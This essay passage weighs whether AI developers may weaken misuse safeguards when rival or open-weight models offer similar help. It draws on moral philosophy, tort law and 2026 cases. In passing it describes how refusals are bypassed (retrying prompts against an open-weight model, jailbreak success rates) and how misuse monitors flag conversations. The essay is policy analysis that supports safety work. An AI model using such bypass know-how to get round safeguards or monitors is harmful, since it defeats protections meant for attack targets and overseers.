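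An influence operation against a Japanese politician shows that a model's refusal can fail to stop such a campaign, and that a developer can learn about the campaign by monitoring how the model is used. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

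According to OpenAI, the user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in one report and found matching posts on several websites. They banned the user and published their findings. If the user had edited the reports with one of the local models, OpenAI would probably have learned none of this.

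The case is weaker evidence that visibility prevents harm, because the posts OpenAI found had almost no audience and banning one account did not end the wider effort. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese groups that used ChatGPT although they could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT. It banned them too, but their posts had also attracted little attention.

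A simple comparison shows when monitoring could prevent more harm than refusing. Suppose a developer can either refuse malicious requests or answer them while watching the users. If it refuses and a share d of the users switch to a substitute, their average chance of success is dq. If it answers, their chance would be p, but monitoring leads someone to stop a share m of the attacks that would have succeeded, which leaves p(1 − m). Monitoring alone prevents more when

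m > 1 − dq/p

If 60% of refused users switch to an equally good model, monitoring has to stop more than 40% of the attacks to do better than refusing. If all of them switch, monitoring does better if it stops any attacks. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest where a perfect substitute makes refusals useless.

The comparison counts only attacks that someone stops. Banning a user is not enough to stop an attack, because the user can switch models, just as they could after a refusal. Monitoring users therefore helps only if the developer can do more, such as warn a company whose network is under attack. The comparison also assumes that users stay on a service they know the developer is monitoring, and that answering requests does not attract new users.

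Developers usually monitor requests as well as refusing some, so a refused request is still recorded. They lose the most visibility when refusals drive away persistent users whose later requests would have revealed more. Many of these users may be legitimate, like the Hugging Face team that had more than 17,000 attack events to analyze while investigating a break-in at the company, according to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* Once such an organization switches to an open-weight model, its staff can use the model for anything, including requests that a closed service would have flagged.

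A defender of the marginal-risk argument can accept all this and still propose dropping the refusals and keeping the monitoring. That would work for long operations such as an influence campaign, where the developer has weeks to notice a pattern. But when a single answer could supply the missing step toward a biological weapon, monitoring is too late, because the developer can't take the answer back after noticing who asked for it. The most careful attackers may use a private model from the start, and then neither refusals nor monitoring would affect them.

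## Does it excuse a developer that others would have given the same help?

A developer that wants to drop a safeguard because of a rival's model makes a causal claim and a moral one. The causal claim is that dropping the safeguard would hardly change the total harm. The moral claim is that dropping it is therefore permissible. Evidence about switching rates and rival models bears only on the first. Even if that evidence were conclusive for some capability, the moral claim would need a further premise:

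An act is permissible if the total harm would have been the same without it.

In other settings, most people reject the premise that someone is excused for helping if others would have given the same help. It would excuse a contract killer whenever the client had a second killer ready to do the job.

### The chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover remarks that if this excuse worked, almost any wrong act could be defended in a similar way.

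He still takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks what is right depends on consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, summarizes his view as being that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference. Much of his paper argues that such acts are rarer than they seem.

People sometimes mistake a small difference for none. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later with moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice one missing bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every lost lunch, and calls this the principle of divisibility. He does not apply it to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections,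 where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning does not change the result.

The principle counts against a developer whose weaker safeguard adds half a percentage point to some risk, but it doesn't apply to a developer whose blocked users would all have succeeded with a perfect substitute, because that developer has added no harm to divide.

For cases like that, Glover looks at side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do useful research instead, and refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues. A scientist who accepts the job will look like a hypocrite when campaigning against such work. Anthropic's 2024 clause had the same weakness. It let the company lower its safeguards while promising to press the government for regulation, and by Glover's reasoning, lowering them would have made its case for regulation less persuasive.

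Glover concedes that side effects don't always decide the question. His scientist might have no influence, a large family to support and no other job prospects. A small AI company with few customers could make a similar argument, but a market leader could not, because other companies watch what it does.

Glover also considers fairness. If several people are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the others have to push harder, whereas a person who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A developer that drops its classifier may be more like the person who stops pushing, because its rivals still pay for their own classifiers and may lose customers who are tired of refusals.

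Someone could instead reject the idea that only consequences matter. Glover discusses a principle he names after the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. An executive could accept that criminals will get attack code somewhere and still refuse to supply it. Glover objects that keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people. He cites Bernard Williams's story in which soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveler shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Keeping a redundant classifier usually does far less harm than letting nineteen people die, so the objection is weaker here, although the classifier does burden the security engineers it blocks.

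### Two suppliers who each changed nothing

Suppose a criminal asks two companies' models for code to attack a hospital. Both models supply it, and the criminal runs both programs at the same moment. Either program alone would have shut down the hospital's computers.

| Company A | Company B | Does the hospital lose its computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | Safeguard on | No |
| Safeguard on | Safeguard off | Yes |
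| Safeguard off | Safeguard on | Yes |
| Safeguard off | Safeguard off | Yes |

The last row shows what happened. Each company can truthfully say that the hospital would have lost its computers even if that company's safeguard had been on. If each company is responsible only for the difference it made alone, neither is responsible for any of the harm, although the hospital would have kept its computers if both safeguards had been on.

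In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a case with the same structure, in which X and Y shoot someone at the same time and either shot alone would have killed. Parfit held that an act harms someone only if the person would have been harmed less without it, so on his definition neither X nor Y harms the victim. He thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly, and proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes bystanders. In the hospital case, that group consists of both companies.

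The answer changes if Company B turned its safeguard off only because Company A had already done so. If A had kept its safeguard, B would have kept its own and the hospital would have been safe. A alone is then the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Similarly, Parfit blames only X in a case where X has fatally poisoned someone and Y then kills the victim a few minutes early. Y does this because it is the only way to save another person's life and the victim is about to die anyway.

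This gives some support to clauses like OpenAI's, which let a company relax a safeguard only after a rival has done so. But if the first company to relax a safeguard knows its rivals have such clauses, it cannot excuse itself by saying that its decision makes no difference, because the decision may lead them to relax theirs too.

Parfit later changed his mind about groups. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) separates what would be right if a person knew all the facts from what is right given what the person has reason to believe. Judged by all the facts, X and Y together act wrongly but neither does so individually. Judged by what X had reason to believe, X acts wrongly if X had no idea that Y was about to shoot. A company that drops a safeguard without properly testing the rival's model is in X's position, because even if that model turns out to be a perfect substitute, the company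 had no good reason to think so when it decided.

Parfit argues that if both shooters know what the other will do, even a slight chance that the other will hold back is a reason to hold back, provided that doing so has no downside. Safeguards do have downsides, so the size of the chance matters. In the earlier example, where two companies had both removed the safeguards from their closed models, restoring one company's safeguards would prevent no successful attacks, but restoring both companies' would prevent 16.2. Suppose the downsides of a company's safeguards are as bad as one successful attack. The company should then restore them if it sees more than about a 6% chance (1 in 16.2) that the other will follow.

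*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a reply to Parfit, argues that intentions decide whether an act is wrong in these cases. On that view, a company may act permissibly if it relaxes a classifier to stop it from blocking hospital security staff, but wrongly if it does so to win the attackers' subscriptions, even if the effect on total harm is the same.

### Putting effort where it changes the outcome

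The best consequentialist defense of dropping a redundant safeguard is that the people who maintain it could do more good elsewhere. Parfit gives the clearest example. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to stand on a platform, where their weight will be enough to raise the lift that saves the miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people.

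If all five stand on the platform, each could claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. That is more than the ten lives the fifth person could save elsewhere, so someone who wanted the largest share of the credit would join the other four, and ten people would needlessly die. Parfit concludes that the fifth person should go where their help changes the outcome. By the same reasoning, engineers who maintain a classifier that stops nobody should work on one that does stop people.

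This is a strong argument against keeping a safeguard merely to avoid feeling responsible. But the fifth rescuer is justified in leaving because he goes to help ten other people. A company that cancels a classifier and keeps the money is like a rescuer who leaves and helps no one else. To use this defense, the company would have to say which safety work the savings will pay for and why that work prevents more harm than the classifier did.

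The rescuer is also certain that the other four are enough. A developer has only an estimate, and Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. He gives the example of a nuclear engineer who disregards a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Suppose a biology classifier looks redundant but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Keeping it saves 100 lives on average, ten times as many as the fifth rescuer saves by leaving.

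### A dispute about marginal risk itself

The 2026 blog post whose readers discussed the example of three reckless developers argues more broadly against making marginal reasoning a normal part of AI policy, whatever individual developers' motives.

The first objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't make a risk acceptable. The author imagines a laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would still be unacceptable if a second laboratory were just as careless.

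That is right, but marginal-risk accounting would lead to the same conclusion. Either laboratory could fail, just as either of two AI systems might escape control, so the second laboratory hardly reduces the risk that the first adds. The marginal argument is strongest for a different kind of case, a misuse safeguard whose blocked users all switch to something equally good.

The author's second objection is that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. Developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, but each has less reason to agree if it considers only the small risk it adds. This objection is strongest when the substitute is another company's closed model. An agreement can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it could still cover the next release.

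The third objection is that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. The author argues that if the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

The strongest reply to this arithmetic is the commenter's example of the reckless developers, each with an 80% chance of building a deadly AI and a 10% chance of making it safe. With n of them, the chance of catastrophe is

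0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The commenter is right, because the third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total instead of a third. But the three developers are identical, so each could claim to be the third. If all three did, their reported additions would sum to 8.64 points, and no developer would count the remaining risk, more than 80 points, as its own. The hospital's two suppliers were the most extreme case of this problem.

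When the risks are small, the original rule of thumb works well. Three independent systems with a 1% chance of disaster each create a total risk of about 2.97%, and each adds about 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. A very small marginal figure can mean either that a developer is harmless or that catastrophe is likely whatever it does, and only the absolute risk distinguishes the two cases.

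Another commenter doubted that anyone justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and argued that developers build it because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future. Anthropic's collective-action reasoning is closer to this claim than to the marginal-risk argument. The claim is harder to test than one about substitutes, and it needs its own evidence. Even if a company's participation does improve the odds, the company may still have no good reason to drop a particular classifier.

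### How courts treat the same excuse

Courts have long dealt with defendants who say the harm would have happened anyway. They usually apply the "but-for" test. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, defines an act as a factual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The person suing normally has to show that the act was more likely than not a factual cause of the harm.

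A developer can easily turn a marginal-risk argument into a defense under this test, and the defense can succeed even when the safeguard was valuable. The American Law Institute notes that when the evidence comes from comparing groups, courts have generally let a jury consider the claim if exposure more than doubled the rate of disease. In the earlier example with a weaker substitute, removing the safeguard raised the number of successful attacks from 10.1 to 20, slightly less than double. The safeguard would have prevented almost half the attacks, but on these figures alone no single victim could show that it would probably have prevented the attack on them. Records of what a particular attacker asked for could provide that evidence.

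American law has an exception for harms with several sufficient causes. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, by the law professor Nina Kohn, describes the standard case, from 1920. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another and burned a property. The other fire would have done all the damage by itself, but the court still held the railway liable. Without the exception, a victim of two wrongdoers could be worse off than a victim of one, because each wrongdoer could avoid liability by blaming the other.

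Williams and colleagues apply this idea to AI with an analogy about asbestos, which causes the cancer mesothelioma. In their example, a worker was exposed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. No single mine could have prevented it by protecting the worker, but they write that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable. They describe the danger to AI companies as real in principle but say they have not done a full legal analysis.

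A real asbestos case supports the general point but doesn't fit the analogy exactly. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Ford Motor Company v. Boomer* (2013) concerned James Lokey, a state trooper who died of mesothelioma after years of supervising vehicle inspections in which mechanics blew dust out of brakes. Ford argued that his earlier work at a shipyard was a more likely cause. The court rejected a strict but-for test and held that a company can be liable if exposure to its product was, more likely than not, sufficient by itself to cause the disease, even if there were other sufficient causes, including innocent ones. The court still overturned the verdict against Ford and the brake maker and sent the case back, because the trial judge had given the jury a confusing test.

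In the analogy, no single mine's exposure is enough on its own, so the Virginia rule would hold none of them liable. The Restatement has a separate approach for doses that combine to reach a threshold, but the court declined to use it for mesothelioma because medicine had not identified a threshold dose. The hospital example fits the Virginia rule better, since either company's code was enough on its own.

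Other courts are less generous to victims. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts keeps the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The Pacific Legal Foundation reports in *Texas Supreme Court requires proof of causation in asbestos cases* that a trivial contribution among many causes does not lead to liability in Texas.

British courts relaxed the but-for rule for a different reason. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords restated the rule and explained that mesothelioma was an exception because science could not establish which exposure had caused the disease. Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* explains that victims in these cases need only show that a negligent exposure materially increased the risk, and can recover full compensation from any one defendant. A similar rule for AI would help a victim who knew that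 an attacker had used one of several models but not which one. But the British exception covers mesothelioma, so courts would have to extend it to AI.

Nobody knows how courts will apply these doctrines to AI. Lior (2024) finds in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars writing about AI liability have mostly avoided causation. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims in pending chatbot suits will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. It is also unclear whether courts will treat a language model as a product, which would allow claims that don't require negligence.

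The exception for several sufficient causes fits poorly when an attacker uses only one of the available models, as most probably will. The Virginia court described the exception as covering causes that were operating when the harm occurred, and an unused model was not operating. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have turned to the other model, and the court would have to decide whether that was true of this attacker. Another question is whether the second cause must also be wrongful. Kohn reports that the American Law Institute was considering barring claims where the second cause is innocent. If courts adopted that limit and regarded publishing an open-weight model as lawful and reasonable, the developer of a closed model could escape liability by pointing to the open one.

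A developer sued for negligence can also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument is much weaker if the company identified the danger, built a safeguard against it and then weakened the safeguard because of a competitor. OpenAI's clause requires the company to publicly acknowledge any such change, and the acknowledgment would be especially clear evidence that the company knew what the safeguard was for when it decided to relax it. It would not prove that the change caused a particular attack, which is a separate question.

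## Which safeguards are still worth keeping?

A developer that wants to weaken its safeguards because a rival's model offers similar capabilities has to decide which ones, since the rival's model makes some less useful than others. A refusal has little effect on someone who can get the same answer elsewhere, but a record of what that person asked may still help an investigator.

| Safeguard | Main costs | Whom it stops best | Effect of a good substitute |
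|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refused legitimate requests | People who ask once and give up | Loses most of its value against anyone willing to switch |
| Classifiers | Wrongly blocked requests, some computing | People who try to trick the model | Loses value task by task, as the substitute catches up |
| Identity checks with trusted access | Paperwork, waiting, shutting out people who can't get verified | Anonymous attackers | Stops fewer attackers, but still spares verified users from the classifiers |
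| Monitoring | Computing, staff, privacy | Long or repeated operations | Keeps its value while attackers stay on the service |
| Account bans | Investigators' time, wrongly banned customers | Attackers who struggle to open new accounts | Loses most of its value unless the developer also warns victims or the police |

The last column is a judgment. No developer appears to have measured a safeguard's value before and after a substitute arrived.

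### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training is cheap to run because the model itself learns to decline, but it lets some requests through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 36%. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more broadly for accounts it considers high-risk, so that other users face fewer refusals.

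Refusals by an open-weight substitute hardly lower an attacker's chance of success. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version with 3.5% of the previous generation's computing overhead and a refusal rate of 0.05%, measured by running the classifier in the background on a month of real traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreak that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight target questions. A good classifier therefore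 doesn't have to add much to the cost of running a model.

Classifiers became much broader as models became more capable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). When they do, Claude Opus, a less capable model, answers instead.

This fallback gives blocked users less reason to leave. Someone who gets a flat refusal may look for another model, but someone who gets an answer from Opus gains by leaving only if the other model is better. If they stay, the developer can also keep monitoring them. However, a malicious user still gets whatever help Opus will give.

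### The cost to legitimate users

The average refusal rate can be low even when a safeguard heavily burdens a few people. If one request in a thousand comes from a virologist, and a classifier blocks half of those requests and no others, the overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

Biologists had a similar experience with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

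Anthropic justified the restriction partly by marginal risk, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If true, that would be a strong reason to keep the classifier, but the biology trials described earlier cannot confirm it because they had no group using an open-weight model.

Safeguards also make models less useful to security professionals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes changes that made the cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. The model is now allowed to look for software flaws, but requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs or run penetration tests (authorized attacks on a client's systems) still go to Opus.

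Test scores give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they stopped the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The earlier Fable 5, which had broader safeguards, scored 42.0%, lower than Opus 5 at 52.3%. Anthropic says its safeguards probably lowered the Fable scores but does not say by how much.

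OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Neither company has published how many defenders it wrongly blocked or how much the delays harmed them.

### The case for relaxing

The strongest argument for relaxing a classifier is that it prevents fewer attacks once a substitute is available, but still blocks just as many innocent requests. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a month and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If the classifier prevents ten attacks a month, it blocks 5,000 innocent requests for each one. If it prevents only two after a substitute arrives, the figure rises to 25,000. At ten minutes lost per request, people lose about 4,200 hours for each attack prevented. Most people would accept that loss to stop an attack on a hospital, but not to stop a minor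 fraud.

Restrictions can also push defenders toward open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect and adapt these models and run them on their own computers, so they depend less on a few companies. A developer that keeps blocking security staff may lose them as customers without denying attackers anything.

A company can also relax a classifier for a small share of users first and turn it back on if misuse rises. This works best for minor hacking tasks, where each mistake does limited damage. It is much riskier for biological weapons, where one answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

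### Trusted access

Identity checks let a developer help some legitimate users without relaxing the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic has separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If 30,000 of the 50,000 wrongly blocked requests in the example came from people who could pass such checks, verifying them would prevent 60% of the wrongful blocks and leave the classifier in place for everyone else.

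Vetting takes time, however, and favors people at established institutions. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model only to a set of US organizations. By November, it had expanded both programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it also has a commercial reason to widen access.

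Once an open-weight model does a task as well as the developer's model, an attacker can avoid the developer's verification by using the open-weight model instead. The developer could then stop requiring verification for that task and keep it for harder ones.

### Monitoring and bans

Developers can now monitor conversations cheaply, although they still need people to review the results. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, the system catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong, but the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

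Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of 10 million conversations were harmful, the system would correctly flag 780 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score so reviewers can start with the worst.

More thorough monitoring takes more computing. In August, OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it covered. That system checks for models misbehaving during training and testing, so monitoring customers could take a different amount.

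Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, and some companies will use a service only if it keeps no record of their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public test of a system for these companies in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests, but the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer does any human review. This suits a company worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it is weaker if the company itself is the attacker.

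When banned users can switch to a similar model, the value of an account ban depends mainly on what the developer learns and whom it tells. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate after the cases in its September report. Only one of those cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. These models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the low count may also reflect how new Fable 5 was, since it had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

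### What a few months of protection is worth

If open-weight models take several months to catch up, a safeguard on a new model is most valuable in those months. Suppose it prevents 10 successful attacks a month until a substitute arrives after 5 months, and 2 a month afterwards. In its first year, it prevents

(10 × 5) + (2 × 7) = 64 attacks

Without the substitute, the safeguard would have prevented 120 attacks in the first year. With a lag of 4 months it would prevent 56, and with a lag of 7 months, 80. In the second year it prevents only 24, so a developer that looked only at that year would greatly underestimate how many attacks the safeguard had prevented.

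With the same numbers, it can make sense to remove the safeguard later. If its downsides each month are as bad as 3 attacks, its net benefit over the first five months is equivalent to preventing 35 attacks. Each month after that, it does more harm than good, and keeping it for the whole year lowers the net benefit to 28. If its downsides are only as bad as 1 attack a month, the developer should keep it.

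The safeguard may have delayed some of the 64 attacks rather than prevented them. If 30 of the attackers blocked in the first five months waited for the substitute and then succeeded, the safeguard would have prevented 34 attacks in the year and given the targets of the other 30 a few months to prepare.

The advantage also returns when the developer releases a better model, because open-weight models need time to catch up. The developer could therefore narrow its classifier instead of removing it, allowing tasks that open-weight models already do well and blocking those they can't yet do. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 find flaws but not exploit them fits this pattern, although the company presented it as a way to help defenders.

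### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave it only to a group of organizations, about 150 according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The program, Project Glasswing, was part of a more than $100 million effort to secure critical software.

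Two months after Mythos Preview went to selected organizations, the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, with safeguards. The open-weight GLM-5.3 followed about five months after Mythos Preview. In that time, the selected organizations could search their own software for flaws, fix them and send the fixes to users. Getting the fixes to users can be the slowest step, and attackers can learn from the fixes in the meantime.

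AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly protected systems, and recommended installing security updates regularly, controlling who can access what, configuring systems securely and keeping detailed logs. Organizations without access to Mythos Preview could still take these steps, because none of them requires an advanced AI model.

Critics doubted that restricting Mythos Preview was necessary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If the two were equally useful for real attacks, the restriction gave defenders less than five extra months. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so only attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could use it as a substitute.

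The restriction also disadvantaged defenders. A software company outside the chosen group had to wait for Fable 5, whose safeguards redirected much of the relevant work to a weaker model. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the head start prevented.

### Two decisions about slowing down

Two later decisions show how companies explain costly precautions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

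OpenAI gave three reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It did not mention rivals' models, but that omission is weak evidence of how it would treat a misuse classifier. The statement mainly concerned models acting without authorization during training, and a rival's model does little to reduce that danger.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and rated Astra Critical on September 1. The company judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. A marginal analysis would also have favored strong safeguards, because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while the open-weight Kimi K3 had scored 32.2%.

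Anthropic's decision concerned misuse more directly. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", he wrote (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. That delay was for security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

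In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes the release pause to the quality of Anthropic's own classifiers. He also argues that Anthropic can make the world safer than it would be without the company, partly because other developers copy its practices. This is a marginal argument too, but it favors stronger safeguards, since a good classifier may also reduce harm from rivals' models if rivals copy it.

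Amodei also opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Rivals' progress therefore affects how long Amodei thinks developers can wait.

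Neither decision tests the argument for dropping a redundant safeguard, because both involved models more capable than any open-weight alternative. A better test would be whether a company keeps a classifier that covers only tasks an open-weight model already does well.

### A procedure for deciding

A developer could review a safeguard in five steps:

1. State the baseline. Name the task, the kind of user, the substitutes and the date. For example, the baseline might be organized criminals building browser attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026.
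2. Estimate q, a blocked user's chance of success with the substitute, and d, the switching rate, as ranges. Suppose a safeguard blocks 900 people who would each have a 2% chance of success without it. If q is between 0.8% and 1.6% and d is between 40% and 90%, the safeguard prevents between 5 and 15 successes. If its costs are as bad as 3 successes, the developer should keep it. If they are as bad as 8, the developer needs better estimates first.
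3. Test each safeguard separately, with the others still running. If refusal training stops 60% of attempts and a classifier stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 92%. Removing the refusal training would lower that to 80%, while removing the classifier would lower it to 60%. Testers can measure this on a private copy of the model without exposing the public to it.
4. Set a review date before a substitute is likely to arrive. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking start at about four months, so a review three months after release would be reasonable. A strong new open-weight model should trigger an earlier one.
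5. Write down in advance what evidence would reverse the decision. A developer that keeps a safeguard might agree to relax it if a trial found that the relevant users did equally well with an open-weight model. One that relaxes a safeguard might agree to restore it if malicious requests from new users rose by more than a stated amount, or if the substitute turned out to fail against real targets.
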